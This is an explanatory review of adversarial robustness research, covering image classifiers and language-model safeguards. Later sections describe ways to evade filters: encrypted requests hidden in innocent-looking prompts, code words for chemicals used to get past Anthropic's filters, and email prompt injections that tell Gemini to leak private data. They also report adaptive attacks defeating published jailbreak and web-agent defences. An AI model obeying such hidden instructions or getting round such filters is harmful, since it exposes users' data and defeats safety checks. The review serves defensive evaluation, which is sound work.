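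The extra data may also be easier to obtain than the theorem suggests. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into ordinary mistakes and answers that change under attack. Measuring the changes takes no labels, so unlabelled examples can supply most of the additional data. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models.

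### Geometry in many dimensions

On an ordinary globe of radius 1, the northern hemisphere and a strip 0.05 wide just south of the equator cover 52.5% of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 10,001 dimensions, a hemisphere and a strip of the same width cover all but about three parts in ten million. Any other region that makes up half the sphere covers at least as much when a strip of that width is added around it.

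Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) use this fact in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* to derive a limit on classifiers. If a classifier assigns at most half the sphere to some class, the rest of the sphere is at least as large as a hemisphere. If that class's inputs are also spread evenly, nearly all of them are either misclassified or within 0.05 of a point that the classifier labels differently. This holds however the classifier works or was trained.

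The weak point is the assumption about how inputs are spread. For images with values between 0 and 1, Shafahi and colleagues show that the share of safe inputs is at most

$$U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. $U$ is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread. A standard image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 150,528 values, and a change of length 10 shifts each value by six or seven steps out of 255 if spread evenly. Without $U$, the safe share would be about $2\times10^{-275}$. But if a class used only half the range of each value, $U$ would be at least $2^{150{,}528}$, a number with more than 45,000 digits, and the formula would no longer rule anything out.

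The sphere and cube theorems count any change in the classifier's answer. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes work by other researchers that starts from the classifier's ordinary mistakes and measures how many inputs lie close to one. If inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 10,000 dimensions and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong, more than 99% of inputs lie within 0.05 of a mistake. To reduce that share to 1%, the classifier's ordinary error rate would have to be about one in ten trillion.

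Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested whether real images behave this way. They searched image collections for a region that contained a set share of the images but had few others nearby, since a classifier could make all its mistakes there and still be robust elsewhere. They found such regions, and in most settings the implied limit on robustness was far higher than the best models of 2019 achieved. The geometry of the data therefore explains only part of those models' weakness. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that a more accurate estimate strengthened this conclusion, but argues that a realistic limit must also account for the labels. The 2019 paper did not show that any training method could produce a classifier whose mistakes all fall in such a region.

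Schmidt and colleagues also object that a geometric limit of this kind applies to every classifier, including human vision, so it cannot explain why people easily recognise images that fool machines.

### Prompts that no fast filter can catch

The geometric results concern small changes to numbers, so they have little to do with chatbots. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that screen prompts from outside the model. They use cryptography to prove that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

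The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. For example, squaring 2 five times, keeping only the remainder after division by 33 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can skip the squaring, because a theorem about remainders lets them replace $2^{32}$, the result of five squarings, with $2^{12}$, which also leaves 4. With huge secret primes and a billion squarings, the puzzle's maker can still use this shortcut, but as far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

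An attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The encrypted request looks like random bits. A text generator normally picks each word partly at random, so the attacker can generate an innocent-looking prompt by using the encrypted bits in place of random ones. A model with a copy of the generator can recover the bits from the words, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and follow it. The filter receives what looks like ordinary text and has too little computing time to solve the puzzle.

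The model in this proof is built to find hidden messages and follow them. Ball and colleagues accept that it is contrived, but point out that vulnerabilities that once seemed artificial have led to real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. Testers have already used a much simpler form of the idea to get past Anthropic's filters, by having a model use code words for chemicals. But a real chatbot may not be able to decode a well-hidden request, and its developer can train it not to follow one. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that are as powerful as the model or can inspect its internal workings.

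Checking the answer instead of the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem. Ball and colleagues prove that a model's harmful outputs can be indistinguishable from safe ones, even to a filter that runs longer than the model. But the proof assumes that harm is hard to recognise in the text. That might be true of a business plan with subtly discriminatory effects, but it is less plausible for a usable weapon recipe, which a novice has to be able to read.

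### A guarantee from random noise

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a way to turn any classifier into one with a provable guarantee. The system adds independent random noise to every value in many copies of an image, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough majority, no small change to the image can overturn it.

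Suppose the noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5 and the original classifier answers "stop sign" on 99% of noisy copies. An attacker changes the image, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Nobody knows where the other 1% of the cloud lies, so the proof assumes the worst arrangement, in which every point beyond a flat boundary directly in the attacker's path gets a different answer. For a bell curve, 99% of the probability lies on the near side of a boundary 2.326 standard deviations from the centre. The attacker has to move the cloud's centre all the way to this boundary before "stop sign" loses its majority, so the guaranteed radius is

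$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)=0.5\times2.326\approx1.16$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the leading answer, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A change of length 1.0 moves the cloud by two standard deviations and still leaves "stop sign" with at least 63% of the votes.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates a lower bound from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on their hardware, while classifying it without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

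Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a guarantee out to a given radius.

| Certified radius | Certified accuracy on ImageNet, 2019 | Ordinary accuracy of the same system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised the figure at radius 0.5 to 71% by cleaning the noisy copies with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise.

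These radii are small. A change of length 1.0 could alter one value by the full 255 steps or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 allows every value to shift by 8 steps, which would give a length of about 12 across the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image. A sticker that changes a few thousand values substantially is also far outside the certified region. Cohen and colleagues prove that their radius cannot be improved without knowing more about the original classifier, because for any longer change some classifier with the same vote would fail. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that certify regions of other shapes, but each certificate covers only its own region. A certificate guarantees only that the answer will not change, so an image of a sign that the classifier misreads can have a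 valid certificate.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, question whether random noise is useful for certifying robustness. Their attack fooled one ImageNet classifier on 94% of images, but only 2.5% of those images were misclassified under any of 2,000 random changes up to ten times as large as the attack. They conclude that certifying robustness by noise may take exponentially many samples. Their experiment is a good reason not to test an ordinary classifier with random noise, but it does not undermine Cohen and colleagues' theorem. That theorem covers the majority vote, not the original classifier, and requires only an estimate of the winning class's share of the vote.

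Words cannot shift slightly as pixel values can, so a certificate for language has to cover a different set of changes. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter with a certificate against text added to the end of a prompt. The filter checks the whole prompt, then checks it again with the last token erased, the last two erased, and so on up to a chosen number, and blocks the prompt if any version looks harmful. If the filter recognises a harmful request by itself, adding an ending of up to that many tokens cannot hide it. The certificate does not cover rewording or translation.

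### Zero vulnerability and low vulnerability

Robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, because an attacker may leave an input unchanged. A classifier that makes ordinary mistakes therefore always has some robust error. Suggala and colleagues' definition of adversarial risk excludes those mistakes and allows zero risk in principle, but a useless classifier that gives every input the same answer also achieves zero. Ball and colleagues rule out a fast external filter that is guaranteed to work with every possible model.

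The mathematical results give less reason to rule out a low failure rate than to rule out a rate of zero. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, the lowest possible robust error is the error of the strong feature, which is 5% in their example but would be one in a million if the feature were that reliable. Schmidt and colleagues' theorem shows that robustness requires more data, but does not rule it out. The geometric theorems would exclude low error rates for evenly spread inputs, but measurements on image collections suggest that real images are not subject to that limit. Ball and colleagues' contrived model has no defence against anyone who knows the trick, so it is of little help in estimating how often a filter around an ordinary chatbot would fail.

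None of these results rules out that a real classifier could have the low level of vulnerability an acceptance threshold might require, but the certificates do not establish that it does. Even with the 2022 method and a radius of only 0.5, the classifier had no correct, certified answer for 29% of ImageNet test images. An uncertified image may still be safe, and only attacking the classifier can give evidence either way.

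## Controlled experiments on image and text classifiers

A controlled experiment on adversarial training fixes the attack, its limit and the test inputs, and varies only the training. The most studied case uses the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10 and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. In RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, a network without adversarial training classifies 94.78% of these photographs correctly without an attack and none under attack.

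### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In 2020, one team reported a robust accuracy of 58% for its network, but a stronger standard attack brought the figure down to 53.42%. That standard attack was AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published the same year. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so a developer cannot make a defence look good by tuning the attack badly. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four:

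- Auto-PGD is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- Targeted Auto-PGD pushes the image towards one particular wrong class at a time, using a different loss.
- The targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the smallest change that produces a given wrong answer. It succeeds if that change is within the limit.
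- Square Attack uses no gradients. It recolours random square patches of the image and keeps each change that brings the classifier closer to a mistake.

The second loss is used because the usual one can fail when a network's scores are scaled up. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the network's answers unchanged, but it brings the probability of the leading class so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient then vanishes and the attack stops making progress, although the network is no harder to fool. Targeted Auto-PGD uses a ratio instead. For scores of 6, 4, 1 and 1, it divides the correct class's lead over the runner-up, which is 2, by the gap between the top score and the average of the third and fourth, which is 5. The result is 0.4, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it.

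An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, shows the effect of adding attacks in a small demonstration. An adversarially trained network classified 46 of 50 photographs correctly before any attack. Plain projected gradient descent left 29 correct, Auto-PGD left 27, and a second version of Auto-PGD with the ratio loss fooled the network on one more.

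The measured benefit of a defense can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module to an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, the module raised robust accuracy from 49.12% to 58.66% against 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Against AutoAttack, it raised robust accuracy from 44.28% to 47.28%, less than a third of the first gain.

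AutoAttack can also be too weak. RobustBench generally excludes defences that give attackers no usable gradient, use randomness or run an optimisation when classifying an input, because these often block gradient attacks without making the classifier much more robust. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, and ranks each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. MeanSparse, a module that its developers added to the top-ranked CIFAR-10 network, appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. A modified attack then cut it to 73.10%, so the module may have slightly reduced robustness.

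### The best results so far

Mądry and colleagues' training method reaches 44.04% robust accuracy in RobustBench. TRADES, a method from 2019, reaches 53.08% under an almost identical limit. It replaces the loss on attacked images with two terms:

$$\ell\big(f_w(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(f_w(x)\,\|\,f_w(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term penalises mistakes on the unaltered image. The second measures how far an attack can shift the network's probabilities, whatever the label, and $\beta$ sets its weight relative to the first. Later record-holding models used the same basic method, with changes mostly to the architecture and the data, often adding millions of synthetic photographs.

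| CIFAR-10 model, limit of 8 steps | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Best listed model from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best listed model from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best listed model from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 model still ranked first in April 2026. It misclassifies about 6 of every 100 photographs without any attack, and another 20 under the attack. Robust accuracy rose by nearly 22 points from Mądry and colleagues' method to the best model of 2020, but by only about 8 more in the following four years.

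On ImageNet, the usual limit is 4 steps. The best model listed in RobustBench's documentation in May 2026 had 78.62% ordinary and 59.68% robust accuracy. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report a stronger model, not on that list, with 83.9% ordinary and 71.0% robust accuracy. They limited the computation by showing the network 5.12 billion training examples at a resolution of only 84 pixels, then far fewer at higher resolutions.

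### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers rarely report how accurate an undefended classifier would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares each of 186 models from RobustBench with the best undefended classifier on record and with an undefended network of the same or a similar design. The gaps below are averages, in percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

| Test | Models | Gap to best undefended classifier | Gap to similar undefended network |
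|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per value | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per value | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4 steps per value | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The second gap is a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training, because the first also reflects differences in architecture and training data. The estimate is still rough because, for about half of the models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact design and used that of a related one, in some cases a much smaller network.

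Bunzel's robustness figures need more caution than his accuracy gaps, which do not depend on them. He names a MeanSparse model as the most robust in all four tests, using AutoAttack results alone. On CIFAR-10 under the 8-step limit, RobustBench's best-known figure for that model is 73.10%, which puts it second. On ImageNet, he gives 62.12%, while RobustBench gives 58.92% and ranks the model third. RobustBench also lowers the CIFAR-100 figure from 44.78% to 42.25%.

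*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) provides the cleanest comparison, since it trained the same three ImageNet networks with and without attacks. Without adversarial training, the medium-sized network had an accuracy of 81.71% on ordinary photographs. RobustBench lists the adversarially trained version at 74.04%, with a robust accuracy of 45.24%. Adversarial training therefore lowered ordinary accuracy by nearly 8 points, which is consistent with Tsipras and colleagues' theorem.

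The exchange is worthwhile only if attacks are frequent or damaging enough. Suppose that the undefended network gets every attacked image wrong, as other undefended networks in the ranking do, and that all mistakes are equally bad. Adversarial training then reduces total mistakes only if more than about 14% of inputs are attacks. If a successful attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the break-even point falls below 2%. A company that filters malware has a much stronger reason to accept the loss than one that sorts holiday photographs, which would probably leave the network undefended.

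### What more data and computing power buy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set the CIFAR-10 record and also tried to predict how far the method could go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic photographs, then fitted a formula for the loss:

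$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. $E$ is the loss that remains however large they become. $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The other letters are constants fitted to the results.

With good synthetic data, extra computation is best spent on increasing the network and the dataset at about the same rate. With a hundred times as much computation, each should be about ten times as large. Earlier record-setting networks were too big for their data. Using the same amount of computation as the previous record, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size and gained about one percentage point of robust accuracy.

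Better synthetic images also lower the predicted loss. With synthetic data of the quality available in 2024, the formula predicts a loss of 0.61 after $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations and 0.56 with unlimited computation. With perfect synthetic data, it predicts 0.53 and 0.48. At $10^{25}$ operations, perfecting the data would reduce the loss by more than any further amount of computation could.

Even with perfect data, the predicted robust accuracy levels off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Their record-breaking network needed a little over $10^{21}$, so the prediction extrapolates to roughly a billion times as much computation. The existence of a ceiling seems more believable than its exact height. The formula includes a constant for irreducible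 loss from the start, and small errors in the fitted constants grow when the curve is extended this far.

A small experiment with people gives some independent support. AutoAttack fooled the record network on 2,629 photographs. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can also classify images, then tried to classify the attacked versions. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of them invalid because too few of the four could recognise the original class. One image of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to people. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human viewers made the same mistake as the network.

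A change of 8 steps can apparently alter the right answer for at least some CIFAR-10 images, a question Suggala and colleagues had left open. If people got all the other attacked photographs right, their average accuracy over the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling for networks. But three researchers are a small sample, and the attack searched for changes that would fool the network. An attack designed to fool people could lower the figure.

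Most of the remaining failures are on valid images. With all 727 invalid images removed, Bartoldson and colleagues' network still has a robust accuracy of 79.49%, so it misclassifies about one valid image in five.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, asked a different question, namely whether ordinary training on more data makes a classifier harder to fool. They took 36 existing vision models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and tried six kinds of alteration that need no access to the weights. These included coloured geometric masks over the picture, added objects, noise and changes of artistic style. The average attack success rate followed

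$$\text{attack success rate (in \%)}=55.53-3.16\log_{10}(\text{number of training images})$$

so ten times as much data lowered it by about 3 points. Across the whole range of datasets, the formula gives a fall from 36% to 23%. Extending the line to 5% would take about $10^{16}$ images, several hundred thousand times the largest dataset in the study. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a larger reduction, about 13 points.

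These are correlations among models that also differ in other ways, including size, which tended to increase with the amount of training data. The best model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3% despite being trained on less than a hundredth as much data as its closest rivals. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute much of the difference to careful selection of the training images. Their attacks did not search for the most damaging change to each image, so the results cannot be compared with AutoAttack scores.

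### Attacks outside the training limit

Adversarial training on small pixel changes can make a classifier worse at handling other changes. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 photographs with heavy artificial fog. The undefended network classified 74.4% correctly, compared with 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% for the three adversarially trained ones.

Fog is an unfavourable example for adversarial training. Averaged over many kinds of noise, blur and weather, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 2021 is 82.82% accurate, compared with 73.46% for the undefended network. On the ImageNet version of this test, however, an adversarially trained network is 36.09% accurate, compared with 39.48% for a smaller undefended one. The side effects of adversarial training therefore have to be measured for each kind of disturbance.

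Robustness varies similarly when deliberate attacks are subject to a different limit. Researchers sometimes replace the box with a limit on the sum of all the changes, which lets an attacker alter a few values drastically. Wang and colleagues' largest network has a robust accuracy of 71.0% within the box but 46.7% under the limit on the sum. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) shows that design choices can help. It replaced the layer that first cuts an image into patches with a small stack of convolutions, which scan the image with overlapping filters. The change made networks more robust to the attacks used in training, and improved robustness even more under limits that the training had not covered.

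Physical attacks, such as stickers on a road sign, differ even more from the attacks used in training. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, took networks trained against projected gradient descent attacks and tested them on stickers on stop signs, patterned spectacle frames that fool face recognition, and printed patches. The training helped very little. Networks trained instead on images partly covered by a small adversarial rectangle were much more robust to all three attacks. Adversarial training can therefore protect against physical attacks, but the defender has to guess their general shape beforehand.

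Zimmerli and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained networks on pictures overlaid with geometric masks. The networks could handle masks with a new structure but not masks in new colours. Six volunteers, by contrast, correctly named more than 93% of masked pictures from ten easily distinguished classes at every level of difficulty.

### From a benchmark score to a failure rate

The best robust accuracies correspond to failure rates of about 26% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on ImageNet. Even level 1 of IEC 61508, the least strict, allows no more than 1 failure in 10 demands. The 90% ceiling that Bartoldson and colleagues predict would only just meet that requirement, and reaching it would take a billion times as much computation.

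Robust accuracy is not quite an attacker's failure rate per attempt, because AutoAttack searches at length on each image, with white-box access for three of its four attacks. An attacker with only black-box access would usually fail more often on any single try. But a real attacker can often choose the image, while AutoAttack has to use the one it is given. With five random CIFAR-10 photographs, the chance that at least one fools the best network is about 78% ($1-0.7371^5$).

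A benchmark also counts every mistake equally. Mistaking one breed of dog for another lowers an ImageNet score as much as mistaking a rifle for an umbrella. The score is therefore not enough to judge whether a classifier is acceptable, which also depends on how much harm its likely mistakes would do where it is used. The score also doesn't measure how often people will attack the classifier, or what they will try when they aren't bound by the test's rules. To learn that, experimenters have to let people search freely for attacks.

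### A filter for descriptions of injury

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this with text in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. They chose a deliberately simple rule: a language model continuing stories must not write that somebody gets injured. A classifier estimated the chance that each continuation included an injury and rejected it if that chance was above a threshold. The threshold could be very strict because the model could always generate another continuation, and the strictness did not noticeably reduce the quality of the stories.

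Contractors then tried to write passages that described an injury but got past the classifier. Some worked unaided, while others had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements. Ziegler and colleagues added the successful passages to the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

On ordinary stories, the filter was already very reliable before adversarial training. It cut the share of continuations with an injury from about 2.4% to 0.003%, close to the smallest rate the team could measure. Of 100,000 unfiltered continuations, about 2,400 would describe an injury, and the filter would miss at most 3 of those, or 1 in 800. For a safety function in a chemical plant, that rate would fall within level 2 of IEC 61508, near the border with level 3.

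| Time for a contractor to find a failure | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find each failure. At the speeds in the table, a person with the tool would still find about 90 failures in a 40-hour week, down from about 185. A filter can therefore seem reasonably safe when tested on ordinary stories but only slightly hinder someone trying to beat it.

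The experiment is a limited guide to other filters. The contractors needed just one bad passage at a time, which is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak, and they had practice attacking this classifier. The classifier was also small by later standards. But the task was easier to defend than most, because the filter could reject a large share of harmless text with little downside. A chatbot's safeguard classifier, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, has to let harmless questions through.

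Redwood Research became less optimistic about the project later the same year. Its retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, says the team had hoped to build a filter in which no one could find a failure, but fell well short. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on randomly sampled stories, and some of the remaining failures were blatant.

### Larger language models and prompt injection

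In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested whether larger models resist attacks better. They trained language models across three orders of magnitude in size on classification tasks such as spotting spam, then attacked them by adding strings of tokens to the input. Larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Adversarial training helped at every size, and larger models learned from fewer adversarial examples, though each took more computation.

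They also compared how much computation each side needed. When the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the old success rate by less than doubling its own. Suppose, hypothetically, that each doubling by the defender forces the attacker to use 1.5 times as much computation. After ten doublings, the defender uses about 1,000 times the original amount and the attacker about 58 times. The attacker may still run out of money first, because the starting costs of training a model and attacking it once are very different.

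Defenders fared better against attackers as models grew. Zimmerli and colleagues, summarising this line of work, suggest that larger models may eventually give defenders the advantage. That would require the trend to continue well beyond the sizes tested, and attackers to gain less from better models than defenders do.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the results of Google DeepMind's adversarial training of Gemini, a large commercial model. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a language model reads while working for someone else. In the main test, Gemini managed a user's email, and an attacker sent a message with hidden text telling Gemini to pass on private information. Automated attacks generated these messages and revised them based on Gemini's responses. Google then trained Gemini on successful attacks, teaching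 it to follow the user's original request instead.

The training made Gemini harder to attack without noticeably reducing its ability on ordinary tasks, but the success rate of the automated attacks stayed well above zero. Google treats the training as one of several defenses, which include asking the user to confirm sensitive actions. Even a much lower rate could be too high for an email assistant, because an attacker who succeeds once in 1,000 attempts can send the same message to a million people and expect about 1,000 successes.

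## Re-testing published defences with adaptive attacks

Most published robustness figures come from the defence's own developers and don't account for attacks they didn't think of. Several research teams have therefore re-tested batches of published defences, using attacks designed for each one.

### Image defences in 2018 and 2020

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference whose developers claimed, without proof, that they resisted attackers with white-box access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which give an attack no useful gradient to follow. The team defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the limits on the attacker that each defence's developers had set.

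The other two defences used adversarial training, and their claims held up. Mądry and colleagues' network still classified 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. RobustBench, which includes years of later attacks, lists 44.04% for the same method. The second defence saved computation by training with one-step attacks. Its network classified only 15% correctly, even though the attacks could change each pixel by only half the usual limit.

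Thermometer encoding, one of the defeated defences, shows how a hidden gradient inflates a robustness score. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. A slightly brighter pixel usually has the same row, so the loss doesn't change and an attack that follows gradients fails. The network is still easy to fool with changes big enough to flip an entry. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's answer and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient, which reduced robust accuracy from a claimed 50% to 0%.

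The developers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack cut that to 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network had learned to resist only weak attacks.

By 2020, the developers of nearly all new defences were testing them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences. Their attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of an undefended network. The developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. All but one of the development teams acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

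Adaptive attacks reduced the robust accuracy of defences that added other components to adversarial training. One defence used adversarially trained detectors to reject suspicious images. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to withstand attack, but its robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. A second defence discarded random pixels and reconstructed the image. With adversarial training, its robust accuracy fell from 50% to 32%. The same network exceeded 40% with adversarial training alone, so the extra component had lowered the actual robustness despite raising the published figure.

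### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to re-test twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. All twelve failed, most with attack success above 90%. Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change the prompt to keep the model's attention on the user's task. Attack success against these two was as low as 1% on a fixed list of attacks but rose above 95% under adaptive attack.

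The results below come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model does office tasks while reading text that contains hidden instructions. Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, and PIGuard is a filter. The adaptive attack is an automated search that makes up to 800 attempts per scenario.

| Model and defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
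|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, no defence | 35% | 100% | 57% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B with Spotlighting | 1% | 99% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini even without a defence, so a useless defence around that model would have scored perfectly against them. These attacks all use one template that comes with the benchmark, and a model can resist a known template without being hard to attack in other ways. GPT-5 Mini is also the main exception to the overall result, because Spotlighting lowered the adaptive search's success rate there. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would overcome this, but they did not test it. PIGuard blocked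 more attacks than most other defences, but Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it.

Testing a defence with too few attempts can also make it look stronger than it is. When the search succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, it took a median of 37 attempts, so a test that stopped after 37 would have missed about half of the successes. Against the undefended Llama model, the median was 14.

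Three of the twelve defences trained the model on attacks, and they did no better than the rest. Attack success was 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and 96% against Meta-SecAlign, for which the developers had reported 2%. Nasr and colleagues attribute these results to training on weak or ready-made attacks. In their account, only training that searches for new attacks at every step, as Mądry and colleagues' method does, has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack it searches for. Anthropic's safeguard classifiers, which Nasr and colleagues did not test, are also trained on a large prepared sample of attacks, so their training is closer to that of these three defences than to Mądry and colleagues' method.

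### Defences for web agents

A web agent is a model that operates websites for its user. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 defences for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. An attack succeeded if the agent completed a harmful action, such as typing into a fake login form, before the defence intervened. Adaptive attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time against the first group and 91.99% against the second. The lowest success rate against any single defence was 69.8%.

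Adaptation accounts for only part of this, because most of the defences had already failed against fixed versions of the attack pages. With no defence, those fixed pages succeeded about 90% of the time. Adaptation mattered most for the few defences that had worked. Against SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, the fixed pages succeeded 15.9% and 24.3% of the time on the two kinds of agent, while adaptive attacks succeeded 80.6% and 78.3% of the time. All the agents ran on a small model, so a stronger agent might refuse more of these attacks on its own.

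The detector WARD was trained to resist adaptive attacks on text, yet attacks succeeded against it 92% to 96% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then retrained one version on their own attack pages. The attack success rate on the fixed set of pages fell to 0%, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one kind of agent and 76.7% for the other. Users would probably switch off a detector that interrupts so often. The comparison did not include a new adaptive attack on the retrained detector.

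### How to test a defence properly

Between them, these studies recommend most of the following procedure:

1. State the threat model and make a claim that others can test, such as 90% accuracy against an attacker who has the weights and may move each pixel by 8 steps.
2. Finish the defence, then design attacks with full knowledge of how it works. If the defence changes afterwards, design new attacks.
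3. Run several attacks, and count an input as safe only if all of them fail on it. Two attacks that each fool 30 images out of 100 may together fool 60, which leaves a robust accuracy of 40%, not 70%.
4. Increase the budget until the success rate stops rising. When Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps against the adversarially trained detectors and restarted the attack ten times, accuracy fell by only one more point.
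5. Check for hidden gradients. Many small steps should work better than one large step, white-box attacks better than black-box attacks, and gradients better than random guessing. Larger changes should fool the classifier more often, and unlimited changes should always fool it.
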